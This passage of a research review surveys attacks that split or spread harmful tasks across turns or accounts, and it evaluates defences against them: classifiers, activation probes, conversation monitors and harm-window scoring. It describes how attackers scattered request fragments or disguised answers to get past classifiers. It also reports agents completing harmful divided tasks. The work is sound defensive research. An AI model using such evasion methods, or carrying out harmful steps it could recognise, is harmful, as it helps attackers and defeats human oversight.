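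In the formal version, an adversary has a set of models. At each turn she chooses one, sends it a prompt and reads the output. She succeeds if any output meets a harmful condition, such as being working malware. An ordinary safety test covers only the case where the set contains one model. A second model helps her most when the two fail for different reasons. For example, a frontier model, one of the most capable available, may be able to do the task but refuse, while a weak model agrees but lacks the skill.

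In one experiment, the adversary wanted a program that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never produced one alone, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, succeeded in 2 per cent of 300 cases. Together they succeeded in 43 per cent. Opus did only harmless work, so training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably would have made no difference.

Jones and colleagues also gave the divided task to each model alone, which separates the effect of dividing the task from the effect of adding a stronger model. Llama 2 70B succeeded in only 3.3 per cent of cases this way, so almost all the gain came from Opus. Mixtral 8x7B, which is more capable than Llama 2 70B, gained less from Opus. It succeeded in 25.3 per cent of cases unaided and 31.3 per cent with help from Opus, a difference that could be due to chance.

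GPT-4 graded the programs, because paying experts to grade 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some of the researchers struggled to judge the programs without a model's help. In another experiment, the researchers graded explicit images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. A combination of two image models succeeded on 14, 30 and 54 per cent of the prompts in three sets, compared with at most 4, 2 and 12 per cent for either model alone. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement.

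### DecompBench

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested agents. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated company with its own databases, code, messages and stored files. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, sabotage and the harassment of employees. Almost half involve falsifying audit records or financial crime. According to Williams (2026), in *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers*, the benchmark is meant to show developers how an attacker could spread an attack over several queries.

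Earlier researchers had divided existing harmful tasks into pieces. Kothamasu and colleagues thought this could leave signs of harm in the pieces, so they designed their tasks to be divided. Each whole task had to be plainly harmful, need several dependent actions, and be too hard for a weak model without safety training, but each step had to be harmless by itself.

The divided tasks have between three and nine steps, with an average of six. To check that the steps were harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues ran each step through three guard models without the rest of the task. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3 per cent of the steps harmless, Granite Guardian 97.0 per cent and Qwen3Guard 96.5 per cent. In a sample of 150 steps, human labels matched the guard models' labels in 95 to 99 per cent of cases.

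Seven agents then received every task in both forms. For the divided form, the researchers erased the conversation after each step to imitate an attacker who uses a different account each time. Only the changes the agent made to the company's systems carried over. The researchers counted a task as completed only if the agent met every condition for a successful attack, such as adding a particular row to a database.

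| Agent | Whole tasks (%) | Divided tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents: refused | 88.3–96.4 | 5.5–16.6 |
| Six agents: completed in full | at most 2.8 | 42.7–68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: refused | 23.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: completed in full | 15.7 | 32.0 |
| Unaligned Llama 3.1 8B: refused | 0 | not tested |
| Unaligned Llama 3.1 8B: completed in full | 0 | not tested |

The six agents include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and smaller models from the same companies. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, refused few tasks even when they were not split up.

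An agent that refused any one step was counted as refusing the whole task, so a typical task gave it six chances to refuse. If each agent's decisions on the steps were independent, the six agents' refusal rates on divided tasks imply that they refused only about 1 to 3 per cent of steps, no more than the share the guard models had flagged.

The unaligned model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. It refused nothing, but completed none of the 253 whole tasks. This shows that the tasks require capability as well as compliance. If any compliant model could do them, an attacker would have no reason to divide them or to use a stronger model.

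The experiment doesn't show how much the stronger agents add, because the unaligned model never got the divided tasks, which may be much easier. The six agents' uplift would be 43 to 68 percentage points over the unaligned model's score of zero. But anyone can download Qwen3-Coder-30B, which completed 32 per cent of the divided tasks. Against that baseline, the uplift is between 11 and 36 points, which is still substantial, though a stronger open model would reduce it further. Jones and colleagues' control, in which the weak model also works on the divided task, would have given a better estimate.

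Even when the tasks were divided, the six agents failed to complete between 32 and 57 per cent of them. Across all seven agents, refusals accounted for 2.8 to 32.1 per cent of the failures. In the remaining failures, the agent tried to do the task but made a mistake, usually because it could not operate the company's systems correctly. Lack of skill therefore prevented more of the simulated attacks than caution did, and more skilful agents may complete more of them.

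So far, however, the more capable agents haven't always been more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer divided tasks than GPT-5 mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. But they counted only explicit refusals as safety behaviour, so an agent that became suspicious and left a step unfinished without explicitly refusing would have counted as unskilled.

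### Attacks within one conversation

Other researchers keep all the messages in one conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers tried to get 240 kinds of harmful answer from a small Llama model with one of four defences. Up to three testers attempted each kind, with 30 minutes apiece. They succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences whose developers had reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. Against three of the defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

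About 92 per cent of the successful attacks took more than one message. The extra messages may explain why these attacks worked, but no tester was limited to one message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of human ingenuity. The researchers urge caution in comparing the human and automated results.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Unsafer in Many Turns*. They gave agents each of the 365 harmful tasks in their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, in a single message and then in a conversation with an average of about three user messages. The agents completed 16 percentage points more of the tasks in conversation. The increase was 9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 14 for GPT-5.2 and 27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from about 45 to 72 per cent.

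However, only 30 per cent of these conversations divide the task, while the others leave it whole and conceal it in some other way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.4 per cent of the divided tasks and 73.2 per cent of the concealed ones, a difference within the margin of error. MT-AgentRisk is therefore good evidence that agents are easier to misuse over several messages, but it doesn't show that division is the cause.

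Li and colleagues also propose a defence, ToolShield, which prepares an agent before anyone uses it. When the agent gets a new tool, it reads the documentation, identifies ways the tool could cause harm and tries them in an isolated environment. It then writes a list of lessons from the results, which the developer includes in every later conversation. With these lessons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 22 per cent of the harmful conversations, down from 72 per cent without them. The average reduction across all the models was 30 percentage points.

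In a comparison on 100 tasks, LlamaFirewall, a ready-made set of filters, reduced the attack success rate by only 3 percentage points. On the same tasks, ToolShield reduced it from 88 to 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 81 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The benefit varies so much between models that a developer can't assume one model's result applies to another.

ToolShield didn't cause Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refuse any of 170 harmless tasks. It also caused no false alarms on other harmless tasks that a model had written to trigger them. This is encouraging, but a sample of 170 can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.8 per cent. A rate that high would matter in a service where almost every request is harmless.

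In *SafeDialBench*, Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) examine when in a conversation models begin to give worse answers. They built 4,053 dialogues in English and Chinese, each three to ten exchanges long, and tested 19 models. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 10 on recognising the danger, handling it and staying consistent. In dialogues where the user argued from false premises, the scores fluctuated over the first three exchanges and fell markedly after the fourth.

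Each model tested in these dialogues had to continue a transcript in which GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM had given the earlier answers. If the transcript's third answer accepted a false premise, the tested model had to continue from it, even if it would have rejected the premise itself. Part of the decline may therefore come from the transcripts. The tested models are also old, and GPT-3.5, the main judge, agreed with human experts only a little over 80 per cent of the time.

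The overall scores have another weakness. Each dialogue's overall score is its lowest score for any exchange, so a longer dialogue is more likely to fail even if the model's answers don't get worse. A model with a 5 per cent chance of giving a bad answer in each exchange would fail 14 per cent of dialogues with three exchanges and 40 per cent of those with ten. The scores for each exchange, which show the decline after the fourth, don't have this problem.

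### Evidence that goes unused and evidence that is missing

A multi-turn attack and a decomposition attack across separate accounts can cause the same harm, but they exploit different weaknesses. A multi-turn attack takes place in a single conversation, so the model has all the earlier messages. If it fails to refuse, it may have had enough evidence and not used it.

ToolShield's results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more of the same harmful conversations with the lessons than without them, so the conversations must have contained enough evidence to justify a refusal. If the agent had simply become more suspicious of everything, it would probably have refused some of the harmless tasks too.

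*SafeMT* (2025), which tests models that accept pictures as well as text, reports similar results. As dialogues got longer, harmful answers became more common and the models seemed to overlook their safety policies. Reminders during the conversation made them follow the policies again. A reminder adds no information about the user, so it can help only if the model already has the evidence it needs.

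A model may also use the evidence on one occasion and ignore it on another. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated a conversation about impersonating a company executive. In one run, the model refused because "this progression strongly indicates malicious intent rather than legitimate security testing". In another run with the same prompt, it gave technical details and only noted that they could also be misused.

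In DecompBench, almost all of that evidence is missing. The agent sees one step, does it and then loses the conversation. It might notice a strange file left over from an earlier step, but it has no record of who asked for the file or why. Kothamasu and colleagues conclude that current safety mechanisms "fail to reliably reason over cumulative intent". That may be true, but their experiment can't show it because the agents never saw the steps together.

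Keeping records would not help if harmful and harmless requests both arrived from new identities that the defence couldn't tell apart. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) proves that in this case stronger protection necessarily blocks more harmless requests.

Training, reminders and lists of lessons can therefore help when the requests all come in a single conversation, but they can't give the model messages it never received. When the requests come from separate accounts, the company has to connect them itself.

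The researchers could measure the two problems separately by adding a test to DecompBench that sends the same steps to the same agents in one uninterrupted conversation. If the agents then refused most of the tasks, the erased history would explain most of the original low refusal rate. If they still refused only a few, a record of earlier steps would help only if a better judge read it.

Kothamasu and colleagues compare three of their agents' results on DecompBench with results on MT-AgentRisk. The agents refused 7.4 to 24.4 per cent of MT-AgentRisk's tasks when these ran over several messages, but only 1.8 to 6.2 per cent of DecompBench's divided tasks. Seeing the earlier messages may help agents recognise harm, which would explain the difference. But the tasks also differ, and Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that DecompBench's steps contain fewer signs of harm, so the comparison can't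 show which explanation is right.

### How far the results apply to real misuse

The interpretation of DecompBench depends on whether its steps are as harmless as the guard models' labels suggest, because agents are less to blame for carrying out harmless steps. The guard models label 97 per cent of steps harmless, but the average task has six steps. If the flagged steps are spread evenly, between 15 and 19 per cent of tasks contain at least one step that a given guard model would flag. The share is lower if the flagged steps are concentrated in a few tasks. Guard models can also miss harm that a person who knows the company would notice, such as an odd change to its accounts.

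Errors in GPT-4o's judgements are unlikely to explain the main result, a rise of at least 40 percentage points in the six agents' completion rates. About three-quarters of DecompBench's conditions are fixed rules that a program checks in the simulated company's systems. GPT-4o judged the rest, about one per task, and its judgements matched a human reader's on 91 per cent of a sample. Even if every disagreement had wrongly turned a failure into a success, the errors would affect only about 9 per cent of tasks. The human reader was one of the researchers, however, so a second, independent reader would make the check more convincing.

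Success rates from different studies are harder to compare. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn attack method may do better than another simply because it gets more attempts, and that the choice of judge also affects the result.

Synthetic tasks also create problems that real misuse would not. Pramod and colleagues used a model to write records of divided tasks for their benchmark of monitors. The model sometimes acted on the harmful goal before the user requested that step. A real assistant that didn't know the goal would have no reason to do this, so such records may make an attack look easier to detect than it is.

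DecompBench differs from a real attack in other ways. Its steps arrive in the right order and refer to systems that the attacker already knows, and only about a tenth of the tasks include simulated colleagues who could notice what is happening. A real attacker would have to discover some of this information and might be detected while doing so, but could also retry a failed step or change plans after a refusal, which a fixed test doesn't allow.

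An answer can also be harmful in principle but of little use to a criminal. Mai and colleagues worked with police and policy experts to write twelve-message conversations about romance scams, impersonating executives and identity theft. Each conversation had two versions that asked for the same information, one with a stated criminal purpose and one with an innocent purpose. In 20,088 evaluations of 14 models, answers to the innocent version scored an average of 0.86 points higher on a six-point scale of practical usefulness.

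Yet across both versions, 88.5 per cent of the answers received one of the two lowest grades, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Another 5.6 per cent supplied material that was ready to use or better. The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with experts somewhat less than the experts agreed with each other, but the difference is probably too small to change the overall results.

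These results don't contradict DecompBench. Mai and colleagues graded written advice, which a criminal would still have to act on, whereas DecompBench's agents carried out the attack themselves. Both versions of each fraud conversation also had the same stages, so the 0.86 points measure the effect of the stated purpose and not of dividing the task. Mai and colleagues tried only basic methods and expect more determined attackers to get more useful answers.

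A fall in refusals is only part of the evidence needed to show that splitting a harmful task into several requests makes a model more dangerous. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) treats the refusal rate as a diagnostic rather than a safety score, because a partial refusal can still contain useful material and a full answer may add nothing to what the attacker could already do. The important measure is uplift, the ability an attacker gains from the model's help. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) measures uplift from newer frontier models by counting only the tasks that the attacker's own system failed without their help and completed with it.

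## Trials of detectors that read one conversation

A company can set its detector to read only the user's message, only the model's answer, both, or the whole conversation so far. Reading more gives the detector more evidence but usually costs more.

### Separate checks on questions and answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system at Anthropic with two classifiers. One read the user's message. The other read the model's answer as it appeared, without access to the question, and could stop it partway through. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model had written from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list on chemical weapons, for instance, allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

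The system's main purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that work on almost every forbidden question in a subject. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need many reliable answers, so an occasional successful jailbreak would be of little use. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

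*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that Anthropic's researchers later found. In some attacks, the user scattered fragments of a harmful request through a long harmless text and had the model put them together, so the classifier that checked the user's message was given mostly innocent material. In others, the model disguised its answer, for example by referring to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The classifier that checked the answer was given only what looked like a discussion of flavourings, because the explanation of the disguise was in the question. Each classifier worked reasonably well on its half of the exchange, but the harm lay in the combination of the two halves.

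Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of very difficult science questions correctly, but only 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy even less.

### The answer in its context

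Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the user's message, then checks the answer against it as the model writes. Fragments that looked harmless in the question often become recognisable as harmful once the model starts to join them, and disguised content in the answer is easier to recognise when the classifier has read the instructions for disguising it.

Paid attackers, known as red-teamers, tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and each answer had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

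This result is less certain than the number of queries makes it look, because it depends on only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally weak, the exchange classifier would still do this well by luck about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude. A better argument for the exchange classifier is that it has information the separate classifiers lacked, and the attacks depended on that lack. The exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run.

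### A cheap first stage

To save compute, Anthropic, like OpenAI, checks conversations in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens them first, and a stronger one examines only those it flags. Because a first-stage flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, Anthropic can set the first stage to flag conversations on weaker evidence.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, or fragment of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

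Training the probe raises a difficulty about timing. It has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate that shared beginning as 50 per cent likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the error at each position $t$ a weight

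$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the beginning as safe without being penalised for what follows. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy weight and therefore a heavy penalty.

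The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with that of a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
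| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4, against 23.7 per cent for the 2025 system, and says that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent of traffic. The saving in computing is large, but the fall in refusals is weaker evidence for the new design, because the separate classifiers already refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic when the researchers rebuilt them for this comparison. The version with the probe also refused slightly more than the two before it. The 0.05 per cent comes from a month in which the system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic, and it includes any actual misuse that the system flagged.

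The three newer systems together had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A difference this favourable would occur by chance about one time in twenty, though the researchers changed the questions and the rewards between trials. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

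Google DeepMind reached a similar design for detecting cyber misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a probe referring 8 per cent of cases to a language model made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their probes read only what the user sends. Probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes a short harmful passage. A design that picks out the highest-scoring passages worked better. But Kramár and colleagues say they have not fully solved detection in conversations with several turns, and their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

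### The whole conversation so far

Pramod and colleagues tested more directly what a monitor gains from the earlier messages. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working with a user and a set of software tools. In 582, the user divides a harmful task into smaller requests, and another 582 mix unrelated harmless requests into the same tasks. For comparison, 583 contain ordinary tasks. A further 2,828 contain a prompt injection, a harmful instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. In the remaining 1,644, the agent refuses partway through a divided task.

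Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on these transcripts. The main comparison uses one open model, Gemma 4, and changes only what it reads and what it judges. A monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.904 on the divided tasks. One that read the whole conversation so far and judged the purpose of the requests reached 0.960. With at most 10 per cent of harmless conversations flagged, the first monitor missed 22 per cent of harmful tasks and the second missed 4 per cent. Reading the whole conversation also raised the AUC on divided tasks for each of the nine models they tested both ways.

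*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmful conversations were generally easier to separate from harmless ones in a model's activations, as measured by AUC, when the model had read the full conversation than when the history was removed. The separation also improved towards the end of an attack, possibly because the later requests were more explicit.

The 0.904 is surprising, because a monitor that reads one step at a time should do little better than guess if every step is harmless by itself. The model that wrote the agent's messages was given the attacker's goal, and its messages may reveal some of it. A language model that labelled the transcripts also found a step that was harmful by itself in all but 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts. Most of the benchmark therefore consists of harmless preparation followed by an openly harmful step, so it may understate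 how much the history matters when no single step is harmful.

Pramod and colleagues checked whether knowledge of the goal had affected the result. They had the model rewrite 50 of the harmful transcripts without telling it the goal, and the whole-conversation monitor's AUC after eight messages hardly changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. However, they didn't report the same check for the single-message monitor, whose score is the one that needs explaining.

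The early turns of a conversation may contain little of the evidence. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a detector that reads only the first four turns and predicts whether a multi-turn attack will succeed, with an AUC of about 0.65. A content-based defence did no better than chance on the same four turns. Because the comparison was between successful and failed attacks, the 0.65 doesn't show that a detector could tell an attacker from an ordinary user at that stage.

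Rereading the whole conversation after each message also takes more computation as the conversation grows. Over 30 equally long messages, a monitor that does this processes 465 messages' worth of text instead of 30. Probes mostly avoid this because they can carry a running score forward from one token to the next.

### The harm window

AUC and recall credit a monitor for flagging a harmful conversation at any point, even after the damage is done. Cunningham and colleagues counted attacks the same way when they tested their probes on recorded jailbreaks, and they note that this may overstate how well the defence works. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured when the first flag came.

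They define a harm window for each harmful transcript. It opens at $E$, the first message in which the agent commits itself to an action that is harmful in its own right, and closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, the action that completes the attacker's goal. The monitor gets credit only if its first flag, at message $t^*$, satisfies

$$E \le t^* \le O_{\text{exec}}.$$

In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and emails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. A timely flag must therefore come after the draft and before the final message. The typical window for such a flag is ten messages for a divided task but only two for a prompt injection, because the agent reads the injected instruction and acts on it almost at once.

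| What the monitor judges | AUC, divided tasks | Harmful tasks flagged (%) | First flag in the window (%) | AUC, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action in the agent's current message, read alone | 0.904 | 78 | 33 | 0.921 |
| The purpose of the requests, from the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96 | 17 | 0.521 |
| The agent's current action, from the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94 | 43 | 0.985 |
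| The agent's conduct, from quotations picked out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93 | 50 | 0.990 |

The monitor with the highest AUC on divided tasks had the worst timing. Almost all the badly timed flags were early, and late flags were rare for every monitor.

Most of the difference between 17 and 43 per cent comes from the scoring rule, so it is weaker evidence for judging actions than it appears. Because the window can open only on one of the agent's messages, a monitor that judges the purpose of the requests gets no credit when it flags the user's message immediately before, as it often does. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its result rose from 17 to 41 per cent. In practice, a flag on the request would usually be better, since the agent would not yet have acted.

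The figures in the table are also optimistic, because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold for the best timing on the same conversations they used to score it. They scored the monitors again with thresholds set in advance on separate samples of harmless conversations. Averaged over 500 such samples, the best monitor's score fell from 50 to 36 per cent, that of the monitor that judged actions from the whole conversation fell from 43 to 26, and that of the monitor that judged purpose fell from 17 to 4. The monitor that read one message at a time stayed at 33 per cent, ahead of two monitors that read the whole conversation. A longer history makes a monitor more likely to detect an attack, but apparently also more likely to flag it during the preparation.

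It is debatable whether those early flags are mistakes. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message or looking for someone's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no good justification. The labelling instructions did not count preparation as the start of harm, so a monitor was marked wrong if it flagged a forged document before anyone used it. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the scores by 14 to 27 percentage points.

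### Disagreement about where harm begins

Claude Opus 5, rather than a person, labelled the message where the harm began in the divided tasks, without seeing the attacker's stated goal. A model from another company labelled 40 of the same transcripts and chose exactly the same message in 27. The two models disagreed mainly about whether an action was harmful at all.

People also find it difficult to tell when a risk begins. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) examined conversations in which a user might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. Where at least two annotators agreed that there was a risk, they placed its start at the same turn in only 61.3 per cent of conversations. Similarly, the system under test agreed almost perfectly with the annotators about whether there was a risk, but less about when it began. A monitor's timing score therefore partly measures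 how closely it matches one labeller's idea of harm.

A different definition can reverse the pattern of errors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. They divided each conversation into passages and had a language model label each one as harmful or harmless. Under their definition, a harmful request counts as harm even if the model refuses it. The first alarm came within the first harmful passage in 56 per cent of harmful conversations, after it in 28 per cent and before it in 10 per cent. The other 6 per cent had no alarm.

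An alarm on a user's harmful request counts as early by Pramod and colleagues' definition and on time by this one. The two studies also used different tasks and thresholds, so the definition is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Alfano and colleagues read some of the passages in harmful conversations that were labelled harmless but set off the probe. Many seemed harmful to them, so the labelling model had probably missed the harm.

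They also compared probes trained on labels for each passage with probes trained on a single label for the whole conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes trained on passage labels scored 0.84 to 0.90 at finding the harmful passages, while those trained on conversation labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The probes trained on conversation labels were slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.95 to 0.96 against about 0.94. A developer who wants a detector to stop harm as it happens therefore has to train it on passage labels, and can't assume that a detector that scores well on whole conversations will also find the harmful passages.

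Alfano and colleagues' finished probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. Both had thresholds that allowed alarms in at most 5 per cent of a set of harmless conversations. The probe had an advantage because its training labels came from the same process that produced the test. The scores exclude passages whose labels were uncertain. On single requests instead of long conversations, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

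### Conversations in which the model refuses

To test whether monitors respond to the difference between a harmful request and a harmful act, Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts up to a chosen point and replaced the agent's next step with a refusal. In the strictest version, the refusal replaces the agent's first harmful act. The user's history is then the same as in the original, but the agent has done only preparatory work.

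On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these conversations, although their thresholds were set to flag only 10 per cent of ordinary harmless ones. They usually flagged the preparation that came before the refusal, and almost never the refusal itself. They still usually scored the harmful original higher than its matched refusal, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. The main difficulty was choosing a threshold that separated the two without missing attacks.

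Monitors that judged the purpose of the whole conversation did much worse, flagging between 82 and 99 per cent on nearly every model. They typically gave the refusal a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10. These monitors had to judge what the user was attempting, and a refusal that mentions apparent fraud is good evidence that the user is attempting fraud.

Pramod and colleagues treat these flags as false alarms because there was no harmful act to prevent. That is reasonable if the purpose of a flag is to stop the agent, which had already stopped itself. If the purpose is to have someone review the account, most of the flags look correct, because the user did try to get help with a harmful task and may try again with another model. A company could use the same monitor for both purposes, but it would need to measure errors differently for each.

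### Judging words or judging actions

The strongest evidence for judging actions comes from prompt injections. Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contains the malicious instruction, including the harmless transcripts, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.521 because the harmful and harmless transcripts contain much the same alarming text. The same model reached 0.985 on the same conversations when it judged the agent's actions. Judging actions also avoids penalising a novelist for writing a gangster's threat, or a fraud victim for pasting in the message that deceived her.

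Actions are probably also harder to disguise. Pramod and colleagues had a model reword transcripts that a monitor had caught, without changing the harmful act. Of 40 injection transcripts, five got past the monitor that judged purpose and two got past the one that judged actions. For divided tasks, two got past the purpose monitor and none got past the action monitor. These numbers are small, and the attacker could change only the wording, while someone attacking a live system could also change what the agent does.

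The case for judging words begins with harms that nobody can undo. If the agent's first harmful action sends out stolen data, a monitor that waits for the action has to recognise it and stop it in the same step. Let $p_t$ be the probability at message $t$ that the user is planning harm, $L_t$ the damage that stopping now would prevent, and $C$ the cost of interrupting an innocent user. Stopping is worthwhile if

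$$p_t > \frac{C}{C + L_t}.$$

Suppose an interruption costs an innocent user £10. If stopping a harmful conversation would prevent £990 of damage, the monitor should interrupt once the probability of harm passes 1 per cent, which may happen during the preparation. If stopping would prevent only £40, because the user could delete a misleading post later, the monitor should wait until the probability reaches 20 per cent. After the data has gone, $L_t$ is close to zero and stopping achieves almost nothing. The right moment for a flag therefore depends on the harm, and a single window can't identify it for all kinds of misuse.

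An agent's actions are also ambiguous without the conversation around them. Deleting a folder may be routine cleanup or sabotage, and often only the earlier messages show which. The two monitors in the table with the most accurate timing both judged the agent's conduct, using the conversation as evidence. That seems to be the best way to decide when to stop an agent. But the transcripts are an imperfect guide to how real agents behave, because in the divided tasks Gemma wrote all the agent's messages and made up every tool result.

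It works less well for a chatbot that only answers questions, because its answers are its only actions. Suppose the stranger asks one chatbot all his questions about the family at number 12. No answer is harmful on its own, so a window that opens with the first harmful action has no obvious starting point. The harm arises when he gets the last piece he needs, but the monitor can't identify that piece. A monitor could flag him earlier only by inferring a purpose from his questions. The benchmark's closest cases are the 105 transcripts without a separately harmful action, which Pramod and colleagues had to leave out of the timing results because there was no window to score.

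## Trials of detectors that compare conversations and accounts

If the stranger starts a new conversation for each of his questions about number 12, a monitor that reads one conversation at a time never reads two of them together. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much this separation helps an attacker, a comparison that DecompBench lacked. Nine models were given the pieces of two harmful tasks in a single message, over several messages of one conversation, or in separate conversations. The attacks succeeded in 18.7 per cent of runs with a single message, 26 per cent with one conversation and 37.4 per cent with separate conversations. The difference between the last two figures, about 11 percentage points, shows roughly how much more often attacks succeed when a model can't see the earlier pieces. It varied between models, and separating the pieces made little difference for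 Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

A company can recover the lost evidence only if it stores some information about past conversations and can tell which ones are related. Researchers have tried matching conversations by account and by content.

### Questions that require a strong model

To test such detectors, Brown and colleagues first needed harmful questions that would give an attacker a reason to use a guarded model. Each question had to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, and a guarded model had to refuse it. Strong models that didn't refuse it also had to agree on the answer, because a question that no model can answer can't be used to measure how much a model helps.

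GPT-4.1 wrote the candidate questions by turning questions from WMDP, an existing multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones. Three strong models gave the same answers to 4,042 of them, and Brown and colleagues accepted this agreement in place of checked answers. Of these, 1,227 passed the refusal test, which used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Only 50 biology questions passed the final difficulty test, because weak open models could often answer the rest. A separate cybersecurity set has 15 questions.

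GPT-5 got 1.3 per cent of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the attacker split the questions into pieces, it got 45.3 per cent right, or 50.6 per cent with an improved method of splitting. The best conventional jailbreak reached 18.7 per cent. Splitting had no such advantage over conventional jailbreaks against models that refused less. For example, o3-mini got 77.7 per cent right when asked directly, and conventional jailbreaks raised that score slightly more than splitting did.

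The rise from 1.3 to about 50 per cent overstates the uplift, because an attacker who guessed would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right. The attacker's own model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 28 to 33 per cent when it answered the pieces itself. Compared with that baseline, the kind of control Jones and colleagues used, GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is wide.

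Uplift also depends on which model the attacker already has. GPT-5 raised the scores of stronger open models by between 0 and 37 points. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, but it had scored badly alone partly because it refused some of the questions. Qwen3-235B gained nothing, scoring 73 per cent with or without GPT-5. A benchmark of this kind therefore goes out of date as open models improve.

### A record for each user

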